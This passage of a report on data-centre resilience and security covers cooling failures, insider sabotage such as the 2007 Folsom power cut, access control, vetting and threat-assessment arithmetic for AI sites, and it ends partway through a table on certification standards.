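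An operator can avoid this by setting a deadline in advance. If moving takes three hours, it can wait up to three hours for a repair and then move regardless of what the engineers predict. If the repair comes within three hours, it doesn't have to move. Otherwise the outage lasts six hours, twice as long as if it had moved at once, however long the repair takes. The three hours are an assumption, and CME's real figure could be higher, but on that assumption the rule would have shortened CME's outage by nearly five hours. An operator with 16 hours' warning could also get the second site ready before it has to decide.

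### What changed afterwards

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that trading opened normally the following Sunday. CyrusOne told Bloomberg that it had added redundancy to the cooling systems. The company also revised its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site, increased training and began strengthening its equipment in phases. The new procedures address the cause more directly than the extra cooling equipment, which would prevent a repeat only if it could work without the cooling towers.

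The outage led Goldman Sachs to pause a $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, the data centre's owner. Citigroup pointed out that data-centre leases can let tenants leave over deficiencies such as poor cooling. Losing a tenant that way may cost a landlord far more than a better cooling system would have.

CME is moving its fastest markets to a purpose-built Google data-centre region near Chicago. According to The Motley Fool's *CME Group (CME) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), clients will be able to test it in 2027. CME had begun its move to Google before the outage. Using a cloud company will not remove the risk of a cooling failure. In May 2026 an Amazon data centre in Virginia overheated and some of its hardware lost power. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* lists CME and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the companies reportedly affected. Coinbase's core services were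 disrupted for more than five hours. Amazon said bringing extra cooling online was taking longer than expected.

### How quickly the water warms

When chillers stop but pumps keep running, the water already in the pipes and tanks can absorb heat for a while. The time available is

t = m × c × ΔT / P,

where m is the mass of water, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,190 joules), ΔT is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and P is the heat going into the water. For 10 cubic metres of water, a rise of 10°C and a load of 1 megawatt, this gives

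10,000 × 4,190 × 10 / 1,000,000 ≈ 420 seconds,

or seven minutes. At 5 megawatts it takes only 84 seconds.

If some of the cooling still works, P is just the heat that it fails to remove. For a hall that produces 5 megawatts, the same 10 cubic metres of water would last as follows:

| Cooling still working | Heat not removed | Time to warm by 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 MW | 84 seconds |
| 80 percent | 1 MW | 7 minutes |
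| 98 percent | 0.1 MW | 70 minutes |

At Aurora, the long gap between the first warning and the halt suggests that the cooling weakened gradually, or failed and partly recovered, before the chillers stopped working. The case is good evidence that a cooling fault can stop a well-equipped site, but it gives little indication of how quickly a complete loss of cooling would stop one.

The table also shows why switching off some computers can save the rest. With 80 percent of the cooling working, shutting down a fifth of the load stops the water from warming further. outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, powered down some of its computing capacity to reduce heat when cooling failed at one of its data centres on 20 November 2026. The incident lasted 17 hours and 39 minutes.

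### Why liquid-cooled chips have less time

Six days later, CoreWeave had another cooling problem at the same data centre. In a notice carried on outages.live, the company said that liquid-cooled GPU servers in one hall might be unavailable and that it could not yet estimate when they would recover.

A liquid-cooled rack producing 120 kilowatts of heat needs about 2.9 litres of water a second through its chips' cooling plates, if the water warms by 10°C. If a chiller fails but the pumps keep that water moving, the rack has the minutes calculated above.

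A pump failure leaves much less time, because the water in the tanks can no longer reach the chips. Each chip then heats only its own plate and the little liquid inside it. In an invented example, a 1-kilowatt chip sits under half a kilogram of copper holding 50 millilitres of water. The copper and water together absorb about 400 joules per degree, so they warm by 2.5°C a second. If the chip can safely get 30°C hotter, it reaches its limit in about 12 seconds. Real plates differ, but nobody could walk to a pump and restart it in that time.

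Chips protect themselves in two stages. As a chip nears its temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed and voltage, which engineers call throttling. Most of its power use is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If both fall by 20 percent, that part of the power falls to

0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 51 percent,

while the chip still does up to 80 percent of its work. This is a good bargain when cooling is slightly weak. When the coolant has stopped, it merely turns 12 seconds into about 24. If the chip keeps getting hotter, a protective circuit cuts it off.

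With these protections, a brief loss of cooling usually slows or stops work rather than destroying chips. The protections disrupt training more than inference, because one throttled chip can slow thousands of others. Heat can also damage disks, network switches and batteries, so the operator may have to make repairs even if every GPU still works.

### Pumps, storage and separate loops

Keeping the pumps running is the cheapest way to gain time. Carrying away 1 megawatt of heat takes about 24 litres of water a second. Pumping it against a pressure of 3 bar at 70 percent efficiency uses about 10 kilowatts, or 1 percent of the load being cooled, which is little enough to run from a UPS.

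Cooling should not rely on a single UPS, however. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research centre, describes how the failure of one UPS shut down every chiller and water pump at its data centre. Staff had to start switching off computers to reduce heat. The laboratory had three sets of cooling equipment and did not yet know why all three had stopped. A pump and its spare need separate power supplies and separate controls, and the operator has to test them by disconnecting one.

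**Thermal storage.** A site needs about 1,430 cubic metres of chilled water, more than half an Olympic swimming pool, to absorb 100 megawatts of heat for ten minutes while the chillers restart, if the water warms by 10°C. A ten-hour outage would take about 86,000 cubic metres, or more than thirty pools. Storage is therefore useful for getting through a restart or an orderly shutdown, but it would not have kept a site that size running through a failure as long as CME's.

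Separate cooling loops limit how much of a data hall a burst pipe or failed pump can shut down. If each loop serves half the racks, losing one stops half the hall. The whole hall can keep running if every rack can draw on either loop and each loop can carry the full load, but the operator then pays for twice the pipes and heat exchangers. A rack with only one set of cold plates still has a single path for coolant at the chips, so a second loop doesn't protect it from a failure there.

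Leaks are a particular worry when water runs close to electronics. Sensing cables on the floor and trays under the pipes can detect water, and a drop in pressure or coolant level can reveal a leak that they miss. A leak of 1 litre a minute would take more than three hours to empty a 200-litre reserve, which is long enough for someone to find it. A broken hose that lost 2 litres a second would empty the reserve in 100 seconds, so valves have to close automatically. But a false alarm that closes a valve also cuts off the coolant. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces that risk but slightly slows the response.

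Sites with cooling towers also need a reserve of water, because a site with two days' fuel but only two hours' water is protected for only two hours. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.45 megajoules of heat, so removing 100 megawatts entirely by evaporation uses about 147 cubic metres an hour, or about 7,000 cubic metres over 48 hours. That is more than five times the volume of diesel the same site's generators would burn in that time.

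Air-cooled chillers avoid this problem by releasing heat through fans and metal fins. CyrusOne's *2026 Sustainability Report* (2026) says that 79 percent of the company's capacity uses only these chillers. They don't need a continuous supply of water, and they have no towers to drain before a frost. But they generally use more electricity and perform worse on hot days.

### An orderly shutdown

If the cooling cannot recover in time, the operator should shut the machines down before they overheat and shut off automatically. The control system can direct new requests to another site, have training jobs save a checkpoint, and then switch off racks in groups. The pumps should keep running for a while afterwards to remove the heat left in the metal.

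The response has to be automatic, because people need longer than 84 seconds to agree that an alarm is real. A fall in coolant flow should also trigger it, because flow drops before the temperature rises. If saving a checkpoint takes a minute, a hall with 84 seconds has 24 seconds left for everything else. A rack whose pumps have stopped has no time to save anything, so a training run there can only restart from its last regular checkpoint.

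Aurora's chillers came back at limited capacity. An operator restarting in that position has to bring computers back only as fast as the cooling can support them, because turning everything on at once could cause the same failure again.

### Remote interference with the controls

The people who caused the Aurora outage had legitimate access and made a mistake with ordinary equipment. An intruder who gained control of the operational technology (OT) that runs a site's pumps and chillers might be able to do similar harm without entering the building or leaving visible damage. The operator might at first take the attack for a breakdown, and a repair based on the wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

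Most of the public evidence on such attacks comes from utilities. In January 2026 CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reported on an attack in December 2025. The attackers had damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, which kept generating power even so. The attackers also got into the networks of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people, but did not interrupt the heating.

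A wind farm can run for a while without commands, and so can a data centre's cooling if each pump and chiller has a local controller that continues safely when it loses contact with the central system. If all the equipment depends on instructions from one computer, losing that computer may be enough to stop the site. The Polish case is therefore encouraging mainly for operators who have chosen local control.

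Automation makes this choice harder. Automatic controls might have prevented the Aurora outage, and liquid-cooled racks need them. But the Uptime Institute warns that more automation can cause different kinds of problems, and an intruder might misuse each new automatic function. A sensible compromise is to keep the last line of protection off the network. A simple temperature switch wired directly to the equipment can shut it down safely, and no remote command can change the switch's setting.

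### Separation, manual control and vendor access

The standard defence is to keep the building's controls on their own network, apart from the office computers, the customers' servers and the internet. Staff want to see temperatures from their desks, so some sites use a one-way link that lets readings out but no commands in. Separation tends to weaken over time as people add connections for convenience. Operators have to check for these connections regularly, because the network diagram shows the intended design and may not show them.

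Staff also need to be able to run the equipment by hand. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely operating equipment at several electricity companies. Workers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, although the control systems took much longer to repair. In a data centre, hand operation can get the cooling going again while specialists are still checking which computers they can trust, but it would be far too slow to save a rack of AI chips when a pump stops.

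At Aurora, the first repair attempts made the failure worse, even though nobody was interfering. Crews therefore need written steps, drills in every season, gauges they can read at the equipment, and an offline copy of each controller's correct settings.

Access for suppliers and contractors is difficult to secure because they often need to reach the controls remotely. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by the consultancy BRG, advises operators to assume that attackers will target their vendors. The usual limits are a separate account for each person, a second proof of identity at login, and a connection that site staff open for each job and close afterwards. Vendors should be able to reach only the equipment they service, and the operator should record every change.

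These limits are harder to apply where contractors run the site every day. CyrusOne has outsourced facilities work at roughly 50 North American data centres to the property company Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL). Some CyrusOne executives expected this to make procedures more consistent, while others feared worse service. The public accounts attribute the outage to on-site staff and contractors but don't name their employer, so we can't tell from them which executives were right. But an owner that outsources this work still needs enough engineers of its own to judge whether a proposed change to the cooling is safe.

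BRG also recommends examining building readings together with computer-security records. A rising temperature may mean a worn pump, and a login at 3 am may be a technician working late. If both happen within a few minutes, someone should call the technician and check the pump in person.

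## The contractor who cut power to a California control centre, 2007

Late on Sunday, 15 April 2007, a contractor named Lonnie Denison pressed an emergency button and cut the power to most of a data centre in Folsom, near Sacramento. The site belonged to the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which manages most of the state's electricity grid. Computers used to trade electricity went down for a few hours, but no customer lost power. Denison acted on purpose, unlike the contractors who contributed to the Aurora cooling failure by mistake. He got in even though his employer had warned days earlier that he should not have access.

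### The night in Folsom

Denison, 32, was a system administrator at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor that supplied staff to California ISO. The Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning* reports that SAIC had asked California ISO to suspend his access over a dispute, but that California ISO had removed only some of it. On Sunday evening he could not log in to the computer network, but the card readers and a handprint scanner still let him into the building and its high-security inner rooms.

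California ISO (2007) gives the times of the recovery and the evacuation. *Admin Faces Prison for Trying to Axe California Power Grid* (McMillan, 2007) gives the time of the power cut and the date of the plea.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 April, evening | Denison tries to log in and fails |
| 11.23 pm | He cuts the power |
| 16 April, by 3 am | The electricity markets are working again |
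| By 6 am | Technicians have restored all the computers |
| Around midday | After an emailed threat, California ISO evacuates about 500 people |
| About 6 pm | Operators are running the grid from Folsom again |
| 18 April | The FBI arrests Denison |
| 14 December | He pleads guilty |

According to court documents cited in *Suspect arrested in threat to power grid* (Lifsher, 2007), operators could not communicate with the western energy market for two hours. Based on California ISO's own times, trading may have taken up to three and a half hours to return to normal. Twenty technicians worked for about seven hours to restore everything. McMillan puts the total cost at $14,000, or about $100 per technician per hour, so the estimate probably covers little besides labour.

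The emailed threat emptied the site for longer than the power cut had stopped the markets, and locks and badge readers cannot prevent an evacuation caused by an email. California ISO kept control of the grid because its second control centre, in southern California, took over within minutes.

### Why no blackout followed

The power cut hit computers that handled market data. SecurityInfoWatch's *FBI Arrests One in Power-Grid Sabotage* says that California ISO lost control of the computers it used to buy and sell energy in real time. But the Energy Management System, which helps run the grid, kept working. Power stations and transmission lines can run without the trading computers. Demand is also low late on a Sunday night, so operators had less need to buy extra electricity at short notice.

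Matthew St. Amant, a police officer on the FBI's terrorism task force, wrote in an affidavit that the effects would have been far more severe in the morning. California ISO said that its redundant systems prevented any single action from affecting the grid, and it told its board in *Attachment to CEO Report* (2007) that there had been "virtually no material impact". The officer had reason to overstate the danger to support a criminal charge, and the operator had reason to understate it to protect its reputation. They could still both be right, because losing the market computers would have made a busy morning harder to manage but left operators with their main controls.

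The computers helped arrange electricity trades, and California ISO reported no effect on the grid. Some later accounts overstate the damage. A slide in the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), for example, describes the result as a shutdown of electricity between American power grids.

### The case in court

Surveillance footage and his access code identified Denison, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Guilty Plea in EPO Incident at Power Facility*. UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007) reports that he pleaded guilty to attempting to shut down the grid. He faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and the court set sentencing for 29 February 2008.

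Authorities said he was upset with his employer. Prosecutors described a dispute with co-workers and said he had learned only minutes before the power cut that his computer privileges were gone. Nothing in these accounts suggests a political motive. The next day he told a friend that he had tried to "shut off the power grid", so he seems to have expected a much larger effect than he achieved, as Pendley did with his plan to destroy most of the internet.

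Later that year FERC (2007), the federal energy regulator, proposed approving mandatory security standards for the grid's critical computers. NERC had written the standards before the incident, so Denison's actions did not prompt them.

### Why data centres have an emergency power switch

At Strasbourg, backup power kept parts of the site live while firefighters waited. An emergency power-off (EPO) switch cuts the computers off from the grid, batteries and generators at once, and stops the ventilation that could feed a fire. It can also save a worker who is touching live equipment.

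The American electrical code requires a remote switch to disconnect the power in computer rooms that use its more permissive wiring rules, so an owner can often avoid the requirement by following the ordinary rules instead. The code also exempts some critical sites if they have an approved shutdown procedure and trained people always present to carry it out. Local officials may still insist on a switch.

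Data Center Knowledge says that a surprising number of EPO activations come from sabotage or human error. A hinged cover and a clear label prevent many of the errors, such as mistaking the switch for a door release. An alarm on the cover alerts the control room, and a camera records who opened it. Some designs also require two separate actions to cut the power. The button at Folsom was behind glass, which would have stopped someone from leaning on it by accident but would have delayed a deliberate press by only seconds.

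One person must be able to cut the power alone, because someone who sees a colleague being electrocuted has no time to find a supervisor. Requiring a second employee's approval would be a stronger safeguard against sabotage, but it would delay the shutdown in an emergency. The owner therefore has to limit who can get near the switch and how much it turns off.

Suppose a hall has 24,000 AI chips in eight equal zones, each with its own switch. Pressing one switch would stop 3,000 chips, and the others could keep answering users' requests. A training run that used all 24,000 would probably stop, unless it used a scheme like the one Salpekar and colleagues tested, in which the remaining groups of chips continue training.

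With hourly checkpoints, the run would lose at most 24,000 GPU-hours of completed work. If the restart took seven hours, as at Folsom, the idle chips would cost another

24,000 × 7 = 168,000 GPU-hours.

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $336,000, or 24 times the estimate for Folsom. The operator would gain more from practising a quick restart than from saving checkpoints more often. Chips are less likely to overheat in a power cut than in a pump failure, because they stop producing heat without power.

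A fault in the switch's wiring can also shut down a healthy hall, so technicians need a way to bypass the switch during tests. They have to remove the bypass afterwards, or the switch won't work in a fire. Cameras, door controllers and the systems that store their records should have a separate power supply that keeps working after someone presses the switch.

### Which layers work against whom

Data centres put several checks between the street and the chips. Most are better at stopping strangers than at stopping people who work there.

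| Layer | Against an outsider | Against someone authorised to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at reception | Turns away people who are not expected | Does little while the person is on the list |
| Badge reader | Keeps out people without a badge | Limits which rooms the person can enter |
| Biometric reader | Stops most people with a stolen or borrowed badge | Confirms identity, not intentions |
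| Single-person portal | Stops someone from following a worker in | Stops the worker from bringing in a companion |
| Locked cages and racks | Add delay | Work well if each key opens only what the job requires |
| Escort | Keeps a visitor in sight | Works if the escort understands the task |
| Cameras | Can alert guards | Deter some people and help to identify culprits |
| Two-person rule | Adds little | Works unless both people are involved |
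| Removal of access at dismissal | Does not apply | Turns a former worker into an outsider |
| Vetting before hiring | Does not apply | Screens out some known risks |
| Logs | Record failed attempts | May reveal unusual behaviour, often too late |

The badge and handprint readers at Folsom worked as designed. They identified Denison correctly, but nobody had revoked his permission to enter.

Badges and biometrics are much stronger together. A badge shows only that someone is carrying it. In another American case, an employee who disabled a central system for emergency calls used a contractor's badge to enter an off-site store and steal backup tapes. A fingerprint or hand scan might have stopped him. The badge helps the scanner too, by telling it which stored record to check. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches a stranger with any one record once in 10,000 tries. If it had to search the records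 of 1,000 workers instead, the chance of a false match would rise to

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

The tape theft also shows why an off-site copy needs its own list of authorised people. If the same badge opens both buildings, one insider may be able to destroy the equipment and the backup.

Cages and racks help most against people who are already inside. A technician who repairs network cables doesn't need to enter the battery room. A two-person rule can cover work that these barriers can't guard against, such as work on equipment that supplies a whole hall. It also catches mistakes, but only if the second person understands the work well enough to object.

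### Removing access before it becomes dangerous

SAIC warned its client, which some contractors fail to do. The Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre, describes a similar case in which a contractor dismissed a system administrator on a Friday without telling its client, a government agency. Over the weekend he used an unauthorised account to attack the agency's systems, which were down for 12 hours. At Folsom, the client knew there was a problem but still allowed the SAIC worker to enter the building.

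Network logins and door badges often run on separate systems managed by different teams. An operator can link both systems to one personnel record, so that a single change cancels the person's login and badge. The operator should make that change before or during the conversation in which the person learns that their access is ending.

Grid rules have tended to allow more time than that. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports* describes an older standard that gave companies seven days to update their access list when a contractor no longer needed access. One company missed the deadline for a cleaner, but regulators called the risk minimal because the company had already stopped the cleaner from entering the building. At Folsom, the contractor could still enter the building. Later versions of the standard require companies to remove a dismissed person's access within 24 hours, which would still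 be too slow for someone who reacts within minutes. A rule that applies only after dismissal might also miss a worker who is in a dispute but still has a job.

Comparing door and computer records could catch some of these failures. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, an article for the data-centre association AFCOM, advises operators to do this and respond to mismatches. One example would be someone who fails to log in with a suspended account and then badges into a computer room. According to the FBI affidavit, Denison entered a couple of hours after his failed login, which would have been long enough for a guard to cancel his badge. If prosecutors were right that he had only just discovered the login problem, only an automatic link between the two systems could have been fast enough.

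The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), which helps to enforce grid standards, notes that technical signs of an insider attack usually appear after it has started. Colleagues and managers may therefore notice trouble first.

### What vetting can and cannot do

MRO's *Risk Overview* says the grid standard CIP-004 requires background checks. AI data centres have no equivalent that covers everyone with access, though the American Security Project notes that federal AI systems on commercial clouds must meet the government's FedRAMP rules, which include physical security requirements meant to deter insiders. Those rules don't extend to most privately owned infrastructure.

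After Denison was arrested, a prosecutor told the court that he had a history of mental illness and drug abuse. California ISO said it hadn't known this and began to examine SAIC's screening. Stricter screening may not have been the best defence, because most people with such a history never damage anything, and a company that excludes them all gives its staff a reason to hide problems and avoid treatment. MRO recommends making mental health a priority and giving staff safe ways to report concerns. ODNI's *Insider Threat Mitigation for US Critical Infrastructure* (2024), from the office that oversees America's intelligence agencies, treats insider threats as a human problem that technology can't solve alone.

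Screening is also inaccurate when the threat is rare. Suppose one of 5,000 workers intends sabotage, and a check flags 80 percent of saboteurs and 2 percent of honest workers. It would flag about 100 honest people and still have a one in five chance of missing the saboteur. The check may be worth doing, but an employer should investigate a flag before treating anyone as a danger, and should assume that someone will get through.

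Contractors are not necessarily riskier than employees. In the Software Engineering Institute's collection of malicious insider cases, 20 percent of the culprits were "trusted business partners", such as contractors and consultants, and 73 percent were not. Comparing the risks would require knowing what share of all workers were business partners. The collection also leaves out insiders who were never caught.

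### How common insider attacks are

Surveys cited by the American Security Project indicate that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. Wallace (2026), in *Insider Threat Guidelines for Energy-Sector Critical Infrastructure*, distinguishes between negligent, malicious and compromised insiders. MRO reports that 65 percent of insider incidents across all sectors in 2024 were unintentional and 31 percent were malicious. If both sets of figures cover the same kinds of event, which they may not, malicious insiders would cause about one and a half times as many breaches as outsiders (5 × 0.31 ≈ 1.6).

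The data-centre industry is more worried than it was. Kleyman reports that 61 percent of respondents to AFCOM's 2026 survey named human threats, internal or external, among their top concerns. Human threats overtook ransomware for the first time in ten years. The survey can't show whether insiders had become more dangerous, because it measures concern, which that year's well-publicised attacks may have raised.

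Records of sabotage in the electricity industry are inconsistent as well. MRO's overview says there have been no known or reported malicious insider threats to the bulk power system, but the Department of Homeland Security found that disgruntled current and former utility workers had damaged facilities and disrupted sites. MRO's statement is consistent with the Folsom case only if it excludes attacks that hit an operator's buildings without affecting the grid. That would make it too narrow for data-centre owners, who need to protect the building itself.

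Since 2020, at least two technology companies have confirmed sabotage by people they employed or had recently dismissed. In 2023 a former employee of NCS, a Singapore technology company, used still-valid login details to delete 180 virtual servers from a test system. A court later sent him to prison. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with an AI research team's training runs. The company denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars.

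Neither man needed to break any equipment. The ByteDance case is especially relevant to AI because an insider who secretly spoils a training run may waste weeks of computing before anyone notices, while a power cut is obvious at once. Locks and cameras would not have helped in either case, but limiting each account's permissions and requiring a second person to approve changes to important jobs might have.

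### When outsiders go through the wall

In October 2007, six months after the Folsom incident, robbers cut through a wall into a Chicago data centre run by the hosting company C I Host, bypassing its door controls. They attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers. The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure room need to resist entry for as long as its doors do, and a lone night worker needs a quick way to call for help.

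A similar theft from an AI site could cost far more. Kleyman puts the price of one Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight chips, at roughly half a million dollars, so 20 of them would be worth about $10 million. Each weighs about 140 kilograms, which hinders thieves more than saboteurs, who don't have to carry the servers away.

The outer fence and vehicle barriers delay people like these robbers. Inside, an alarm on a wall or in an empty room can be more useful than another badge reader because it can detect someone who has avoided the normal route.

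### Doors that have to open for people leaving

Safety rules generally require people to be able to leave a building quickly without a badge, a key or special knowledge. A single-person portal is too slow for this. If each person takes ten seconds to pass through, 60 people need ten minutes, so data centres need separate emergency exits.

An emergency exit can stay locked from the outside while a handle opens it from the inside, even in a power cut if the handle moves the lock mechanically. Electromagnetic locks need power to stay shut, so they usually release when the fire alarm sounds or the supply fails. The owner can put an alarm and a camera on each exit and send a guard to check when one opens. After an evacuation, staff should let people back in one at a time and search rooms where doors were left unlocked.

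Maintenance creates a similar conflict. A technician may need to open several cages quickly to find a leak, and if the operator makes this too difficult, staff may prop doors open or share keys. A better arrangement is to grant access for a particular job for a few hours, and let an on-call manager extend it.

### AI sites under construction

A finished data centre may have a fairly small staff, but the largest AI campuses can have thousands of builders on site at once, working for many subcontractors. Some halls start running while builders are still working on the next. If staff and builders use the same gate and badges, the finished hall is exposed to everyone on the building site. A separate fence, entrance and access list for each finished hall keeps most builders out.

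Frequent departures make prompt removal harder. Suppose a site has 5,000 builders who each stay for six months on average. About 10,000 people leave in a year, or 27 a day. If the operator takes seven days to cancel a badge, then at any time roughly

27.4 × 7 ≈ 190

people who no longer work there still have valid badges. With a 24-hour limit, there would be about 27. Badges that expire every evening unless a supervisor renews them would reduce the number further, and they don't depend on a subcontractor remembering to report each departure.

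Builders also install things that later workers can't easily see, such as pipes behind walls and cables under floors. Inspectors can photograph and test this work before anyone covers it, and the operator can compare the result with the plans. Rules for government-grade secure rooms also control who may build them. For ordinary AI sites, careful inspection is probably more practical than deep background checks on every builder, and it also finds honest mistakes.

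Kleyman reports that 84 percent of AFCOM's respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, and that stricter vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes. At handover, the operator should also replace the locks, door codes and passwords that builders used, and issue new badges only to people who still have work to do. If an installer's password still works on a controller, a former contractor still has access, much as one did through the hand scanner at Folsom.

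## How threats are assessed: NIST's draft and the SL5 standard

No operator can afford the strongest version of every defence, such as badge readers, fire walls, spare chillers and blast panels. A threat assessment should show which of them a site needs. It covers what an attacker could damage, who might try, how likely an attack is and how much it would cost. Two documents from 2026 apply this kind of thinking to AI data centres: a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the SL5 standard, which a non-profit task force wrote with help from people at leading AI companies. Both concentrate on the computers and the information in them, so an operator worried about sabotage of the building has to work out for itself much of what the site needs.

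### From a list of assets to a test

The operator first lists what the site needs to keep working and how long each item would take to replace. The list includes things the operator doesn't own, such as the nearest substation. A rack of chips may cost more than a transformer but matter less if the transformer would take much longer to replace.

Next, the operator decides which attackers to consider, and estimates the yearly chance of each kind of attack and the loss it would cause. Multiplying the two gives an expected yearly loss. Here is an example for a site worth $5 billion, with invented figures:

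| Event | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider stops a hall for a day | 2% | $5 million | $0.1 million |
| An intruder damages outdoor equipment | 0.5% | $40 million | $0.2 million |
| An arsonist destroys a hall | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| A military strike destroys the site | 0.05% | $5 billion | $2.5 million |

The total is $3.8 million a year. About two-thirds of it comes from the military strike, whose probability has the least evidence behind it. If the true chance of a strike were 0.5 percent, the total would be $26.3 million.

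One way round this problem is to set a design basis threat, which is the strongest attacker that a site's defences must withstand, regardless of how likely that attacker is. The idea comes largely from the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets one threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a bomb. It keeps the details secret and tests power stations with mock attacks at least every three years. It does not require owners to defend against an enemy state, because that is the government's job.

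Some data-centre customers have begun to write similar requirements. In July 2026 the Russian insurer VSK was looking for a building to house its equipment. According to Kommersant, the building had to withstand a direct hit from a drone weighing up to 350 kilograms, flying at up to 350 kilometres an hour and carrying the equivalent of up to 80 kilograms of TNT. An engineer can design a wall to meet those figures and check whether it does, but can't do that with a general request for "drone protection". A more powerful drone could still get through, so the customer also needs a copy of its data elsewhere.

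The last step is to test the defences. Staff can time how long guards take to reach a door, disconnect a pump to see whether its spare starts, or restore a service from the off-site copy. Kleyman recommends joint exercises for the security, building and computer teams, with scenarios such as someone impersonating a contractor, a drone overhead or a power failure. These exercises often show that two teams were each relying on the other. The operator then corrects the assessment and repeats it when the site or its enemies change.

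### When hardening pays for itself

Roman Chustuzian, an investor, estimates that anti-drone measures for Russian sites amount to 5 to 10 percent of a site's cost, and that a site loses 87 percent of its value in an attack. TechRadar attributes the 87 percent to "experts" in one place, but it names only Chustuzian and doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. The estimate is still useful for showing how an owner's calculation works, because it supplies two of the numbers needed.

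Let c be the cost of hardening and L the loss from an attack, both as shares of the site's value. Let f be the fraction of that loss which hardening prevents. Hardening pays for itself if the chance of an attack during the site's life is greater than

c / (f × L).

If hardening costs 5 percent and prevents the whole loss, the break-even chance is 0.05 / 0.87, or about 5.7 percent. The table also includes an underground site. People in the industry told Kommersant that such a site would probably cost about 40 percent more, mostly because of higher running costs.

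| Extra cost | Break-even chance if hardening prevents the whole loss | If it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 23% |
| 40% (underground) | 46% | 92% |

Over fifteen years, lifetime chances of 5.7, 11.5 and 23 percent work out to about 0.4, 0.8 and 1.7 percent a year. The last column, where hardening prevents half the loss, is probably more realistic for ordinary measures. Chustuzian's 5 to 10 percent would buy shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections, which do much less against a direct hit than against fragments or a small drone. Underground construction would be worth its cost only if the chance of attack were at least 4 percent a year, which few owners outside a war zone could expect.

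The calculation understates the case for hardening because it leaves out months of lost business, which Chustuzian treats as an addition to the 87 percent. It may also leave out the servers. He told Kommersant that a 20-megawatt data centre costs about 12 billion roubles without its servers, and that the servers cost more than the building and its engineering. If his percentages refer only to the building, but hardening protects the servers equally well, the break-even chance falls by more than half. It would fall further for an AI data centre full of scarce chips.

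Hardening is harder to justify because the owner pays for it now and avoids the loss later, if at all. If a company could earn 8 percent a year on its money elsewhere, the yearly chance of an attack would have to be about 0.7 to 1.3 percent to justify the same measures, even if they prevented the whole loss.

### Why likelihood is the weakest number

An owner can find out what a wall costs and what the chips are worth, but nobody can estimate the chance of an attack as reliably. Russian insurance prices show how quickly estimates of that risk can change. In the first half of 2026, insuring a data centre against terrorism and sabotage cost 0.03 to 0.06 percent of the insured sum, according to Kommersant. From 1 October it cost 1 to 5 percent.

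If these were yearly rates, as is usual for property insurance, and each equalled the chance of losing the whole site, the chance of a loss over fifteen years would have been 0.4 to 0.9 percent in the spring and 14 to 54 percent in the autumn, though the walls and chips had hardly changed. No hardening option in the table would have been worth buying at the spring rates, but at the autumn rates a 5 percent cost would have been worth paying even if the hardening prevented only half the loss.

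The true risk was probably below the autumn rates, because insurers also charge for expenses, profit and uncertainty. Part of the rise also began before the strikes on Yandex. Kommersant had reported in August on the state reinsurer's new policy, which had a base rate of 1 percent. But even if the true risk was only a fifth of the lowest autumn rate, it was still several times what insurers had charged a few months earlier.

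An owner can sometimes use the insurer's estimate instead of making its own. Insurers told Kommersant that they may consider a site's physical protection and its distance from areas under attack when they set the price. If nets and screens lowered the annual rate from 2 to 1.5 percent of the insured sum, they would save 7.5 percent of that sum over fifteen years. If the site was insured for its full value, the saving would match the middle of Chustuzian's range of 5 to 10 percent. But insurers can change their prices every year, so the owner may not recover the money spent on the nets and screens.

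Most countries have few records of past incidents. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) notes that very few drone incidents at data centres are publicly known, compared with the many at airports. Operators in the United States have no general duty to report intrusions, so nobody knows how many go unreported. Unlike equipment failures, attacks can also shift in response to defences, because a saboteur who finds one site well protected may choose its neighbour.

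Some organisations use scores where they lack frequencies. In January 2026 NERC, which writes the grid's standards, gave the insider threat a likelihood of 3.75 and an impact of 4.67, the highest in its assessment, according to the American Security Project. These scores can help to decide which problem to tackle first, but they can't be used in the break-even formula, because a likelihood of 3.75 isn't an estimate of how many attacks to expect in a year.

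Surveys have the same limitation. In AFCOM's 2026 survey, 58 percent of respondents counted ransomware among their top concerns, and 61 percent named human threats. Kleyman calls this a major signal, but he doesn't say in his article how many people responded or how AFCOM chose them. People who answer a trade association's survey are not a random sample. Even a random sample would need about 2,000 respondents before a three-point gap was clearly more than chance, if people's answers on the two threats were unrelated.

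The American Security Project describes what appears to be the same 61 percent as the share who see "physical security" as a leading threat, up from 40 percent in 2024. Kleyman's wording, "human threats, internal or external", is broader and could include an employee who deletes files from home. AFCOM's figures on actual events are more useful to an assessor. Fifteen percent of respondents reported outages tied directly to supply-chain delays, which is a reason to include long repair times when estimating losses.

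### What a certificate shows

Customers who can't inspect a data centre themselves often ask for certificates. The five most common standards cover quite different things.

| Standard | What the assessor checks | What the customer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
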